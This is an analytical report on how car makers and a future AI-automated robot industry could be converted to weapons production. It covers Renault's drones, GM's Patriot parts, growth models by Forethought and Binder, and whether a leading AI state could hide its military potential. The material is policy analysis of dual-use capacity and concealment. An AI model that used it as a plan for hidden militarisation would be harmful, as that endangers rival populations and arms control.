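Chinese companies dominate the supply of motors, batteries, cameras and electronics for small drones, and both Russia and Ukraine have depended on them. The Ukrainian news site European Pravda (2025) relayed an October 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese parts were a problem for a planned deal to share Ukrainian drone technology with the United States. According to European Pravda, American firms in the deal would have to keep such parts out of their supply chains.

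Exporters can also hide what a part is for. Reuters reported in July 2025 that exporters had labelled Chinese engines for a Russian attack drone as industrial refrigeration units. China says it controls exports of goods with military uses, and it tightened its rules on drone parts in 2023 and 2024. It has also used its position in the trade against American companies. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, a leading American drone maker, which then had to ration batteries to one per drone.

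A country that can assemble drones but cannot make the motors has latent capacity only while its supplier cooperates. By the same reasoning, China presumably has the largest latent capacity in small drones, although it has not fought a war with them. Foreign orders to Chinese companies could also give China's government early warning of a rival's build-up.

### Renault's long-range drone

The French arms procurement agency approached Renault in July 2024, according to Blick's *Renault va produire des drones-kamikazes moins chers* (2026), an AFP report. Six defence companies let Renault's engineers take their drones apart. The engineers began by counting the screws and found about 200 for a metre of wingspan. A consultant who used to work for the parts maker Valeo told AFP that this mattered because a worker needs about four seconds to drive a screw and half a second to fasten a clip.

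Renault and Turgis Gaillard, a small French defence firm, then redesigned a drone called Chorus. They made the wings and fuselage smaller and simpler so that robots could weld them. They also replaced a turbojet costing at least €700,000 with a €15,000 piston engine. The drone will fly as far as with the jet, but more slowly. Ford had redesigned the B-24 for much the same reason, but had far less freedom to accept a worse aircraft.

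Renault confirmed the project in January 2026 (Ruitenberg, 2026, *French carmaker Renault to produce long-range drones for French forces*). French media said it would build the drones at Le Mans, with engines from its Cléon plant, and reach up to 600 a month. The reported sums differ, probably because they describe different stages. *La Tribune* reported an initial contract of €35 million, *Le Monde* later gave about €90 million for development and the production line, and *L'Usine Nouvelle* put the possible value at €1 billion over ten years, a figure Renault declined to confirm.

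The Nation's *Drones?* gives an expected price of €120,000 for each Chorus. At that price, the €1 billion would buy about 8,300 drones, which Renault could build in 14 months at 600 a month. Spread over ten years, the order would come to about 70 a month, leaving most of the line's capacity unused. France seems to be paying mainly to be able to make drones quickly later. Patrick Pailloux, who runs the procurement agency, told the French Senate in February that the drones "will soon be obsolete" and that the point was to prepare Renault to produce in volume if necessary.

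Renault has put its Chorus drone line in a former warehouse of 5,000 square metres, with about 30 workers at first, according to *Le Monde*, as relayed by Forbes Hrvatska. The company says it is not converting existing factories. Sport Mediaset's *Renault oltre le auto* reports that Renault will make only the airframe and will not fit warheads.

In May *Le Monde* expected full production by the end of 2026, while *The Nation* expected the first drones by early 2027. In October Renault was still waiting for orders and had not started its drone lines. If the first production drones arrive in January 2027, they will come about a year after the contract and two and a half years after the first approach, and reaching 600 a month will take longer.

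Renault agreed in June 2026 to make a second drone, the short-range Toutatis, for the defence company Thales. The plan is to make 1,000 a month by 2027, with Thales supplying the munition and secure radio links, according to Space War's *Renault to produce military drone with Thales* (2026). Renault persuaded Thales to use plastic instead of carbon fibre because the drone flies for only a few minutes.

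Car-parts companies have similar plans for production in France. Schaeffler, a German supplier, is helping the drone maker Delair set up a line for about 100 drones a day. Forvia is considering a plant for 1,000 interceptor drones a month. Loeve and Guillaume calculate that these plans and Renault's could together produce 60,000 drones a year. At the rate Zelenskiy claims, Ukraine makes that many in just over two days, though most of its drones are much smaller than Chorus.

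### Two car plants without cars

Volkswagen plans to stop making cars at Osnabrück, in north-western Germany, in the summer of 2027. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Volkswagen was in talks with Rafael, the Israeli state-owned company that makes the Iron Dome air defence system. The Romanian news agency Mediafax, relaying the report, said production could begin within 12 to 18 months if the workers agreed.

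On 7 September Volkswagen (2026) announced an agreement on a "possible sale" of its Osnabrück plant to the investment firm Aurelius Capital and the state of Lower Saxony. Rafael would provide the first project. Globes' *Rafael signs agreement to buy VW plant* reports that the parties had signed only a letter of intent and still had to negotiate the details and get approvals. Auto.cz's *Automobilky hromadně rozprodávají a přestavují továrny* was therefore premature in reporting that the plant was starting to supply parts for Iron Dome. Germany had not bought Iron Dome, so the plant also had no obvious first customer.

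The plant would probably make trucks, generators and launchers, but not the interceptor missiles, according to a German magazine report relayed by Globes. These products suit a workforce that knows how to build vehicles. The plan would not preserve every job. Osnabrück has about 2,300 employees, and Volkswagen spoke in September of a future for more than 1,200, according to JNS's *VW plans German plant sale for Rafael air-defense project*.

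In Canada, Stellantis announced on 9 November 2026 that it had signed an agreement to sell its plant at Brampton, near Toronto, and the plant's equipment to Roshel, a local maker of armoured vehicles. The plant has not made a car since 2023. The companies expect to complete the sale by the end of the year, subject to government approval and other conditions, according to AM800 CKLW's *Stellantis sells Brampton Assembly Plant to Roshel*, a Canadian Press report. Unifor, the workers' union, wants the government to block the sale.

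Roshel builds its best-known armoured vehicle on a Ford truck chassis, so the vehicle suits a car plant. But in September the company lacked a large order. It was bidding for an army contract for light vehicles worth up to C$4.9 billion, and said it could restart the plant quickly if it won, according to *Stellantis Signs Memo with Roshel for Possible Sale of Idle Plant*, a Bloomberg report published by Mint. The head of Canada's car-parts association objected that a plant like Brampton is meant to make 500 to 1,000 vehicles a day. No armoured vehicle maker needs to produce nearly that many in peacetime. Roshel answered that it also wanted to bring civilian car work to the site.

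### General Motors and the Patriot missile

General Motors announced a partnership with Lockheed Martin in June 2026, after a request from the Pentagon, but the two companies had not yet chosen any projects. In August they agreed that GM would make metal housings for the PAC-3 MSE, the Patriot air defence system's most advanced interceptor. GM delivered the first parts 22 days later, according to a Lockheed statement that Journal de l'économie's *Le Pentagone discuterait avec GM et Ford* cites via Fox Business.

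Lockheed says such parts normally take months or even years. GM's 22 days covers only the time to a first batch, and the engineers may have started preparing in June. Neither company has said how many parts GM delivered or how many it can make in a month, so the time GM needs to reach a useful production rate is still unknown.

Having General Motors make housings for Patriot interceptors will not speed up deliveries much unless Lockheed had been short of housings. Jalopnik's *General Motors Will Build Patriot Missile Parts To Help Spread Freedom*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that each interceptor costs over $4 million and takes more than two years to reach a customer, because workers make many key parts largely by hand and some parts have only one supplier. The Pentagon wants more than 2,000 interceptors a year by the end of 2030, which is fewer than six a day, so a car company's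 skill at making thousands of identical parts a day is of little use.

Lockheed Martin still relies mostly on its own plants and says it will spend $8 billion to $9 billion on more than 20 of them by 2030. GM said in June that it was not planning further large investments for its partnership with Lockheed, according to The Spokesman-Review's *GM partners with top U.S. defense manufacturer Lockheed Martin*.

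On 24 November 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Pentagon was also talking to GM, Ford and the parts maker Magna about supplying motors, sensors and other components to specialist drone firms. NDTV Profit's *Detroit Goes To War?* repeated the report and said nobody had signed a production agreement. Reuters could not independently confirm the *Journal*'s report. According to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal, Ford told Reuters that its own talks were about military vehicles and satellites.

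Car executives doubt that small, expendable drones would make money, and they worry that Congress could cut the budget after they had invested. An American serviceman helping to set up a new drone command accepted that orders would have to be large enough to justify converting a factory. He said that the Pentagon had until recently run six separate processes for developing a one-way attack drone, according to a summary of the *Journal*'s report by the Greek news site Newsbomb.

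| Company and product | Position at the end of November 2026 | Time from agreement to output |
|---|---|---|
| Renault, Chorus drone | Development contract; Renault was awaiting production orders in October | About a year to the first production drones, if on schedule |
| Renault, Toutatis drone | Partnership with Thales | 1,000 a month planned by 2027 |
| Volkswagen Osnabrück, launchers and vehicles | Letter of intent | None yet; car production ends in summer 2027 |
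| Stellantis Brampton, armoured vehicles | Signed sale agreement, not complete | No date |
| General Motors, Patriot housings | First parts delivered | 22 days to the first batch; monthly rate unknown |
| General Motors, Ford and Magna, drone parts | Reported talks | None |

### Easy parts and hard parts

Car companies can most easily make things that resemble what they already make. Metal castings, electric motors and small piston engines need new tooling but few new skills. Aster, a Japanese company that earned most of its income from parts for Toyota, now makes motors for the American drone maker Anduril. It entered the business in 2025, and defence already accounts for a tenth of its sales.

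Car plants are also used to making complete vehicles, though armour is harder to cut and weld than car body panels. Drone airframes take more work, because a drone designed by aerospace engineers usually has to be redesigned before a car plant can make it cheaply. Renault has spent much of its time since 2024 on this kind of redesign.

Explosives, rocket motors and seekers (the sensors that guide a missile to its target) are much harder for car makers to produce, because they have no equipment for this work and little relevant experience. ExecutiveBiz reports that L3Harris, a defence company, is expanding production of the Patriot interceptor's propulsion parts, and that Lockheed assembles the finished missiles at its own plant in Arkansas. Such work can be slow. The European Union promised Ukraine a million artillery shells by March 2024 but had delivered only about half of them by then,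 partly because of a shortage of gunpowder and explosives that empty car factories could not have solved.

Approval takes time even for simple parts. Auto.cz, drawing on the car website Carscoops, lists military certification, security checks on staff and different quality standards among the main obstacles. Car companies can usually replace faulty parts under warranty, but a fault in a missile part may not be discovered until the missile misses its target. Governments could relax some of these rules during a war, though they would have to accept more failures.

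### The ventilators of 2020

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, American hospitals feared running out of ventilators. General Motors partnered with Ventec, a small ventilator company, in March 2020. They began production at a GM electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, about a month later and delivered 30,000 ventilators to the government by the end of August. Ford and GE Healthcare licensed a design from Airon, a Florida firm that had been making three ventilators a day, and delivered 50,000 by the end of August, several weeks later than planned.

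Both companies went from agreement to large-scale output in about five months, much faster than car makers did with aircraft engines in the 1940s. They had the advantage of existing designs, relaxed regulations and large, immediate government orders. The pandemic had also closed the car plants, so buildings and workers were free. Ford's machine was simple enough to run on compressed gas without electricity, but doctors doubted it was suitable for many of the sickest patients.

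Ventilator production is a fair guide to how fast a car company could make a drone airframe or motor in an emergency. It is of little use for estimating missile production, because a ventilator has no equivalent of a warhead or rocket motor. Five months is fast for industry, but the ventilators still arrived after the worst fear of a shortage had passed, and many went into a stockpile.

### How much of a reserve is a car industry?

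The car industry is a military reserve, at least in its people and methods. Renault's engineers found savings that drone makers had missed, and GM took weeks to produce a part that usually takes much longer. Car companies also have thousands of suppliers who are used to delivering parts on time at a fixed price.

Sceptics can point out that, nearly five years into the war in Ukraine, no large Western car maker has turned a working car line into a weapons line. GM expected about $700 million of defence revenue in 2026, less than 0.5% of its total sales. The 30 people starting the Chorus line are a very small share of Renault's workforce. Most of the other projects are plans, or attempts to find a use for factories that their owners no longer want.

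The low output of 2026 is mostly evidence about demand, not about how much the industry could make if governments paid for more. Western governments have not placed orders on the scale of 1942 or stopped car production, and companies have little reason to give up profitable lines for uncertain contracts. The harder limit is the supply of explosives, seekers and rocket motors, which more orders for car companies would do little to increase. A large car industry is probably a real reserve for making drones, motors, trucks and simple castings, if the country can also get the components and warheads, but it is a much smaller reserve for advanced missiles.

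Even the drone part of that claim is untested. The case for it will be much stronger if Renault reaches 600 Chorus drones a month and they pass the army's acceptance tests. Ukraine's experience suggests that a country under attack can make millions of small drones without car plants. Car makers may be more useful for larger drones, where welding robots and engine plants save more work.

None of the Western companies hid what they were doing. *L'Usine Nouvelle* published the sites and planned output of Renault's drone programme about a year before the first production drones were due. Employee representatives voted on the programme in February, and managers asked for volunteers to work on the line. A government that wanted to convert such a plant secretly would have to hide the work from trade journalists, unions and several thousand car workers.

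## What an automated robot industry could make, and how quickly it could change over

Nearly every factory conversion so far has depended on human workers, whom managers had to find, train and sometimes house. Several researchers expect AI to remove that dependence. Once AI can control robots well enough to do factory work, factories can make robot workers, which can then build more factories. A state or company with a large lead in AI (an "AI leader") might then own a civilian industry far larger than its rivals'. No such industry exists yet, so the evidence comes from economic models, past production records and today's robots.

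### Forethought's three stages

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls this kind of growth an industrial explosion. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar explain the idea in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They expect AI to automate thinking before physical work, because data on physical tasks are expensive to gather and building factories takes longer than training AI systems.

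In the first stage, people still do the physical work but AI directs them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system can advise them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would double the output of the average worker, and that better management would triple the output of the average firm. Moving office workers to manual jobs could double output again. Together, these gains would multiply output by twelve, which they round to about ten. The gains probably overlap, since the best firms do well partly because they have the best workers. Producing ten times as much would also require far more materials and machines.

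Robots replace the human workers in the second stage. No single robot would copy itself. Instead, many factories would make parts for one another's machines until together they could reproduce the whole system. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long the robot population would take to double:

- American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all of that value had been new capital, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Working day and night under AI management could shorten this to a year or less.
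- An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and twice as productively would do $240,000 worth of work, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But a fast-growing industry has to build new factories instead of renting space in old ones. After allowing for that and for cheaper AI labour, they again arrive at about a year.

Their appendix ends with a less precise estimate of "a few years, rather than months or decades". For comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

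Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Based on past cost reductions in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. In the third stage, microscopic machines would build things even faster. They compare these machines with fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which take about six weeks. Davidson and MacAskill later discuss the case for weekly doubling in *When will AI transform the physical world*. The third stage depends on technology that nobody has, but a military build-up would not need that technology.

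The first method covers only manufacturing, but the mines, power stations and builders that factories need would also have to grow.

### Binder's calculation

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, asks in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) how fast a fully automated economy could grow using today's production methods. He includes the whole supply chain and assumes AGI, meaning AI that can do the work humans can at a competitive cost.

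His data come from the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys ore and electricity. Companion tables list the buildings and machines each industry owns. With both sets, he can work out how much an economy must spend on supplies and repairs, and how much is left to build new capacity.

To illustrate the method, suppose an economy makes only machines, and machines worth $100 million produce another $90 million worth a year. The industry uses up $20 million of these as supplies and $10 million to replace worn-out machines. The other $60 million adds to the stock of machines, which grows at a rate of 0.6 a year. If new machines start work immediately, the stock doubles in 0.693 ÷ 0.6 years, or about 14 months (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2).

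Binder solves the same problem for all the industries at once by finding the growth rate g at which x = Ax + Dx + gBx. Here x is the list of every industry's output, and A, D and B are the supplies, the replacement of worn-out capital, and the capital needed per unit of output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest such rate.

Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), adds the complications one at a time. The table converts its growth rates into doubling times.

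| What the calculation includes | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night, with normal downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Plus the cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Plus dearer mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Plus construction and delivery delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Plus consumption by people | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

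In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes that robots cost $30,000 each. If robots and computing power both cost ten times as much as he assumes, and factories ran as they do now, the economy would still double in just over two years. Later in the paper, he assumes factories change their methods to suit cheap robot labour, which cuts the doubling time to between four and eight months.

The early years would be slower, because annual doubling requires an economy that already makes mostly machinery, metals and buildings. Machinery is about 1 per cent of American output now and would have to reach 17 per cent. In his August essay, Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double after AGI arrived. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. Robot production could go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a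 few years. Binder also found that scrapping existing plant and reusing its parts would save a few months at most, because most of it is in use or the wrong kind.

### Is the growth plausible?

Most of the disagreement with Binder is about whether AI will be able to do all the work. He thought in August that current systems were not close to AGI, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* concedes that economists who predict slow growth may be right that full automation won't happen. Manufacturers have been too optimistic before. In 1985 the chairman of General Motors was creating a factory in Saginaw, Michigan, to run without people. The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* reports that the robots could not tell car models apart or fit bumpers, and that GM eventually closed the plant. Robots that can see and reason should avoid those mistakes but may make different ones.

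Building a robot industry would also take years after the first capable robot worked. A participant in Asterisk's debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans* thought it would take 10 to 20 years to get from the first fully capable humanoid to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. He pointed out that Waymo has working self-driving cars but will need years to replace most taxis. Binder replies to such objections that a few years' delay matters little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for a long-run economic forecast, but a delay of a few years could let rivals catch up with an AI leader before it has converted its industry.

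Averages can also hide shortages. When readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced computer chips would hold back growth, Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital required. He admitted that he had not investigated in detail and that a larger industry might hide a bottleneck. Reducers, the precision gears that turn a motor's speed into force in robot joints, may be an example. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up*, calculate that the world makes enough of the scarcest types for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. They think suppliers could raise output 10 to 30 times in about three years if demand surged, so the shortage would slow growth without stopping it.

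In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers energy the tightest constraint. Growing the economy fourfold with today's methods would use up most of the world's oil. Switching to solar power with four hours of battery storage would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. One reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for reliable power, and Binder agreed.

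Another reader asked who would buy all this output. Someone replied that governments could buy it for an arms race, which has no natural limit. If so, an economy growing this fast may depend more on military demand than civilian forecasts suggest.

### What AI 2027 assumed about car plants

AI 2027 is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. In its 2028, superintelligent AI systems plan new industrial zones in the United States and China. They instruct human workers through phones and smart glasses and convert existing factories to make robots. By the end of the year, the zones are making a million robots a month. On its own, this robot economy would double in about a year.

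*AI 2027* compares this with the conversion of car plants in the Second World War. In a note, Kokotajlo and Lifland say the scenario's conversion goes about five times faster than the wartime one because a million superintelligences are in charge. Their co-author Scott Alexander gives a smaller factor in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten. He says that Willow Run took three years to reach a bomber an hour and that the scenario expects superintelligence to do the same in one year, though he is sceptical.

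Willow Run needed about two and a half years to reach 190 aircraft a month. A changeover five times faster would take six months, which is roughly what the scenario allows, and one three times faster would take ten months. AI could plausibly have saved Ford a lot of time on redesigning the bomber and training workers, but it would have saved less on the special machine tools that delayed the converted engine factories.

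A single plant can already be converted or built in under a year without AI. Denain and Rivière report that Ford switched its Louisville plant to electric vehicles in eight to ten months, and that Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. AI 2027 makes the much bolder forecast that many plants and all their suppliers will convert that quickly at the same time.

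National production records suggest slower growth. By Denain and Rivière's figures, American fighter output grew 2.8-fold a year during the war and tank output 4.5-fold. A reader commenting on Ben Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up* guessed that combat aircraft output grew tenfold in one to two years, then doubled each year. At the 2.8-fold rate for fighters, tenfold growth would have taken a little over two years. Synthetic rubber production, which started from almost nothing, took four years to scale up even with government money.

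A million robots a month is 12 million a year, or 750 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, although AI 2027 counts other kinds of robot too. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, with ordinary human managers in charge, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. AI 2027 has a higher rate two years earlier, and the case for it depends almost entirely on what superintelligent managers could do.

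Kokotajlo and Lifland also compare a factory's weight with the weight of its yearly output to suggest that a robot economy might reproduce itself in less than a year. They estimate that Tesla's Shanghai plant weighs well under a million tons and makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year. But most of the cars' weight arrives as steel, glass and other materials from other plants, and the calculation leaves out the weight of those plants.

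### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots of each kind manufacturers made in 2025, and how fast output has been doubling since 2022.

| Kind | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

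Humanoid output has grown fastest because it started from almost nothing. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America expects companies to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. The 2026 figure is well above the 64,000 or so that the recent trend would give. The bank estimated that the parts for a Chinese humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025 and expects them to fall below $17,000 by 2030, while Western companies were paying $90,000 to $100,000 to build each pilot model. Binder's figure of $30,000 is therefore reasonable for a Chinese robot but optimistic for an American one.

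Most humanoids cannot yet do much useful work. Denain and Rivière say buyers mainly want them for research or marketing, so sales are a poor guide to how many could replace workers. IntelliNews' *China deploys an army of humanoid robots to car factories* reports that Chinese companies have sent humanoids to car production lines, but even this enthusiastic article calls the project an experiment. Binder says today's robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

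Ordinary industrial robots are far more numerous, with about 4.7 million in use worldwide in 2024, according to The Economist. China installed 295,000 that year, more than every other country combined. CSIS's *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution* explains that such robots usually repeat a narrow range of tasks in a predictable place. A factory welding arm can help make weapons, but it can't be used in combat.

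Armies have already tried arming mobile robots. In 2023 US Marines in California mounted an anti-tank rocket launcher on a robot dog that appeared to be a cheap commercial model from the Chinese firm Unitree. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during an exercise with Cambodia. The US Army sent a similar robot to Saudi Arabia that year to test it against drones. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones. People controlled the Ukrainian robots remotely, so the attack is evidence that robots can be useful for carrying weapons, but not that AI can fight with them unaided.

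Six robotics companies, including Unitree and the American firm Boston Dynamics, promised in October 2022 not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. But a company cannot easily stop a buyer from arming a robot, and a government could override the promise in a war.

### Three routes to military use

An AI leader with a large civilian robot industry could convert it to military use in three ways, each of which shortens different steps between a civilian production line and a working weapon.

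| Route | Steps it shortens | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Give existing robots new software | Tooling and workforce disappear; crew training shrinks | Weapons, ammunition, secure radios, trials in realistic conditions |
| Use robots as labour to retool plants | Tooling, construction, hiring and training | Making special machinery, filling warheads, live testing |
| Build weapons on robot production lines | Some tooling; supply of motors, batteries and cameras | Explosives, fuses, seekers, acceptance testing |

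New software could convert some robots to military use within days, because the owner can copy one program to every machine. Loading lorries, digging trenches and carrying supplies are much the same work for an army as for a builder, so robots that already do these jobs need few changes, and even unarmed they would free soldiers to fight.

Preparing robots for combat would take much more testing. A robot trained in warehouses would have to cope with mud, smoke and an enemy who jams its radio and tries to fool its cameras. AI leaders could do some of this testing in simulation, but a simulator's accuracy depends on its data, much of which comes from live trials or real fighting. Most humanoids also run for only a few hours on a battery and are poorly protected against water and dirt. Commercial drones are much better suited to conversion. They are already the most numerous robots that can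 travel more than a short distance, and the war in Ukraine has shown how to arm them.

Using robots as construction and factory workers is slower, but it avoids the trouble Ford had finding, training and housing workers at Willow Run. Once one robot has learned to rivet, the owner can copy the skill to all the others, and robots don't need housing. Denain and Rivière estimate that it would take about 40,000 people to build plants able to make 10 million humanoids a year, and 40,000 to 120,000 to run those plants. A country that already had millions of capable robots could do this work with a small fraction of them.

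Robots could build munitions plants in the same way. They would be especially useful for filling shells, because an accident would kill nobody. They would still have to wait for chemical processes to finish. The propellant in a solid rocket motor, for example, takes days to harden after pouring, and the maker then has to inspect it for cracks.

Production lines that make robots are best suited to weapons that resemble robots. A small drone uses many of the same electronics as a humanoid, and a remote-controlled ground vehicle needs similar motors and batteries, but a line set up to assemble legs and hands doesn't have the moulds for a wing. Renault also had to redesign a drone before its robots could make it. A factory staffed by general-purpose robots should switch products faster than one with specialised machinery, but nobody has yet shown this at scale.

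Binder thinks an automated economy would outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon. He also argues that a few jobs AI can't do would not hold growth back much. If one task in 20 still needs people, workers freed from the other 19 can do it, and output can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. The argument is weaker for military-only steps, because a country with too few explosives plants or test ranges would not gain much from having more workers. Robots could build more of both, but their owner would have to decide to build them, and that decision would start the military work.

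### A worked example

Suppose companies in a country that leads in AI make one million general-purpose robots in the first year, two million in the second and four million in the third, and none wears out. After three years the country has 7 million robots, 1.5 times the number of industrial robots in use worldwide in 2024. The government then takes 10 per cent of them, or 700,000, for the armed forces.

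The doubling time matters less than one might expect. If output doubled every two years instead of every year, the stock after three years would be about 4.4 million, and 10 per cent of that would still be 440,000.

Even if the government always meant to convert some robots, it has an economic reason to wait, because robots assigned to the army in the first year can't help build the next generation. In Binder's example, two countries start at the same size with a growth rate of 0.8 a year. One reinvests everything and the other only half, and after two years the first produces twice as much. Delaying weapons production would give a country more weapons later, provided that nobody attacks it first. An AI leader might keep its capacity latent for that reason alone, with no plan to deceive anyone.

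How soon the 700,000 robots are useful depends on what the army wants them to do. For unarmed work such as moving supplies, the owner might need a month to install and check the software. For combat, if each robot needs ten small munitions before it is worth sending to the front, the whole force needs 7 million. The assumption here is that the country can spare 100,000 a month for them at first, which was the US Army's monthly production target for 155 mm artillery shells during the war in Ukraine.

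| Slowest step | Assumption | Months until all 700,000 are ready |
|---|---|---|
| Software for unarmed work | One month to install and check | 1 |
| Field trials of the armed design | Nine months, with enough munitions already in store | 9 |
| Munitions, output doubling yearly | 100,000 a month in the first year | about 33 |
| Munitions, output growing 1.7-fold a year | 100,000 a month in the first year | about 37 |
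| Testing every robot with live fire | 500 a day | about 46 |
| Munitions, output constant | 100,000 a month throughout | 70 |

Denain and Rivière calculate the 1.7-fold rate for American and European artillery shells after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Under all three munitions assumptions, the army has only 60,000 armed robots after six months, less than a tenth of the force. Doubling the number of robots would still leave only 60,000 armed.

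Some of these delays are easier to avoid than others. If the robots were one-way attack drones with one warhead each, the first 700,000 would be ready in seven months at 100,000 a month, though the army would have to replace them as it used them. Testing one robot in 50 instead of every robot would cut testing from 46 months to about one, but might send faulty robots into battle. Field trials are harder to shorten, because the owner can add test sites but still has to fix each fault before it can find the next.

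An AI leader could also avoid the munitions delay by stockpiling munitions during the three years of civilian growth. At 100,000 a month, it would have 3.6 million by the time it converted the robots, enough to arm 360,000 of them almost at once. But because it would have been making weapons throughout that period, it could no longer truthfully describe its preparations as entirely civilian.

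## Could an AI leader keep the military potential hidden until conversion?

An AI leader could not hide an industry with millions of robots, and it would have little reason to try. It could hide only a plan to convert the robots, software written for that purpose, and military work already under way. Rivals who can see the industry might not see its conversion coming in time to respond, because the robots would look the same until their owner put them to military use. But weapons production and testing might give the plan away. Secrecy may also hardly matter, because a country whose economy outgrows all the others gains power over them before it arms any robots.

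### Why it might work

General-purpose robots could do much of an army's work without new hardware, so an inspector who took one apart would learn nothing about its owner's plans. The difference between a civilian robot and a military one would be in the software, which is very hard for outsiders to check. Hickey (2024), who worked at OpenAI, studied this problem in *The GPT Dilemma* for large AI models that companies can adapt to many tasks. Hickey observed that inspectors can count missiles and read their serial numbers, but would struggle to confirm which model a weapon runs because its owner can change the software so easily.

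An AI leader might also need to tell only a few people. In the earlier cases, secrets mostly came out through people. Pasechnik defected from Biopreparat, German Social Democrats leaked the army's dealings with Moscow, and women who had worked at Alabuga talked to reporters. Biopreparat needed tens of thousands of employees. If AI systems did most of the planning and programming, far fewer people would know enough to expose the secret.

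The innocent explanation would also be true for years, given the economic reasons to delay conversion. Even a government that expected a war might not decide to convert its robots until a month beforehand. Until then, spies would have no plan to find, and their reports of peaceful intentions would be accurate.

This case is strongest for unarmed work, which robots could take over within weeks. It is much weaker for robots that do the fighting.

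### Why it might not

Fighting robots need munitions, and in the earlier worked example a munitions shortage left most of the force unarmed after six months. An AI leader could stockpile munitions beforehand, but rivals would have years to notice the explosives plants and storage sites. The leader would also have to test armed robots in realistic conditions, and rivals routinely watch test ranges by satellite.

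This argument would be conclusive for a country like Germany in the 1920s, which was forbidden to make most weapons. But the most likely AI leaders are the United States and China, which openly own arms factories and test ranges. A rival that saw their munitions output rise would learn roughly how many robots they could arm, but could not be sure whether the munitions were for robots or for artillery.

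Rivals might assume the worst even if they could not disprove the leader's innocent explanation. American leaders acted on ambiguous evidence about civilian plants in Sudan and Iraq, and a robot industry would be far more alarming than a medicine factory. Foreign planners can also read public predictions of its military value. Situational Awareness, a widely read 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted that robot factories would let the leading country dominate "in pure materiel", with millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

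AI may also help analysts detect deception. Hickey expects it to help them combine satellite images, sensor readings and purchasing records, so that a deceiver would have to falsify all of them consistently. He is unsure whether this would outweigh AI's usefulness for producing false information. The balance is presumably worse for an AI leader's rivals, since by definition they have weaker AI.

On present evidence, an AI leader could probably hide a plan and some software, but not enough weapons to arm most of a very large robot force.

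### How robots score

The table applies Vaynman and Volpe's four attributes of distinguishability and two of integration to robots, which they did not score themselves. The scores are for the general-purpose robots that forecasters expect, not those on sale now.

| Attribute | General-purpose robots | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical characteristics | Identical for unarmed work; a mounted weapon is visible | Firm |
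| Development pathways | Same factories, parts and basic software; combat needs separate training and trials | Fairly firm |
| Deployment patterns | Civilian robots would be spread among many firms, and military ones would gather at bases | Weak, since no army has deployed them in large numbers |
| Conversion speed | Weeks for labour, months or years for combat | Weak, since it depends on estimates |
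| Range of uses | Very wide in both civilian and military life | Firm only if the robots work as well as forecast |
| Marginal cost | Falling | Firm for Chinese robots, less so for Western ones |

Most of these point to low distinguishability and high integration, which would put robots in the "dead zone" with recent drones and motor vehicles. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to end up there too. Hickey is more optimistic, rating distinguishability as high for military hardware and medium for software. But he has specialised equipment in mind, such as the Aegis missile defence system. Russia could tell from that system's limited abilities in 2009 that it was aimed mainly at Iran. A robot that can do almost any job would not reassure other countries in this way.

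Today's humanoids would score differently because they still have few uses, which puts them in the same group as nuclear technology, for which governments have accepted intrusive inspections. Drones became harder to limit once cheap commercial models spread, and the same could happen with robots. Inspections would therefore reveal the fewest secrets in the next few years, but that is also when governments will see the least need for them.

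### Growth without conversion

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a Forethought essay he calls speculative, Tom Davidson argues that secrecy may hardly matter. Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to allow complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". Davidson asks whether a country could gain one through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

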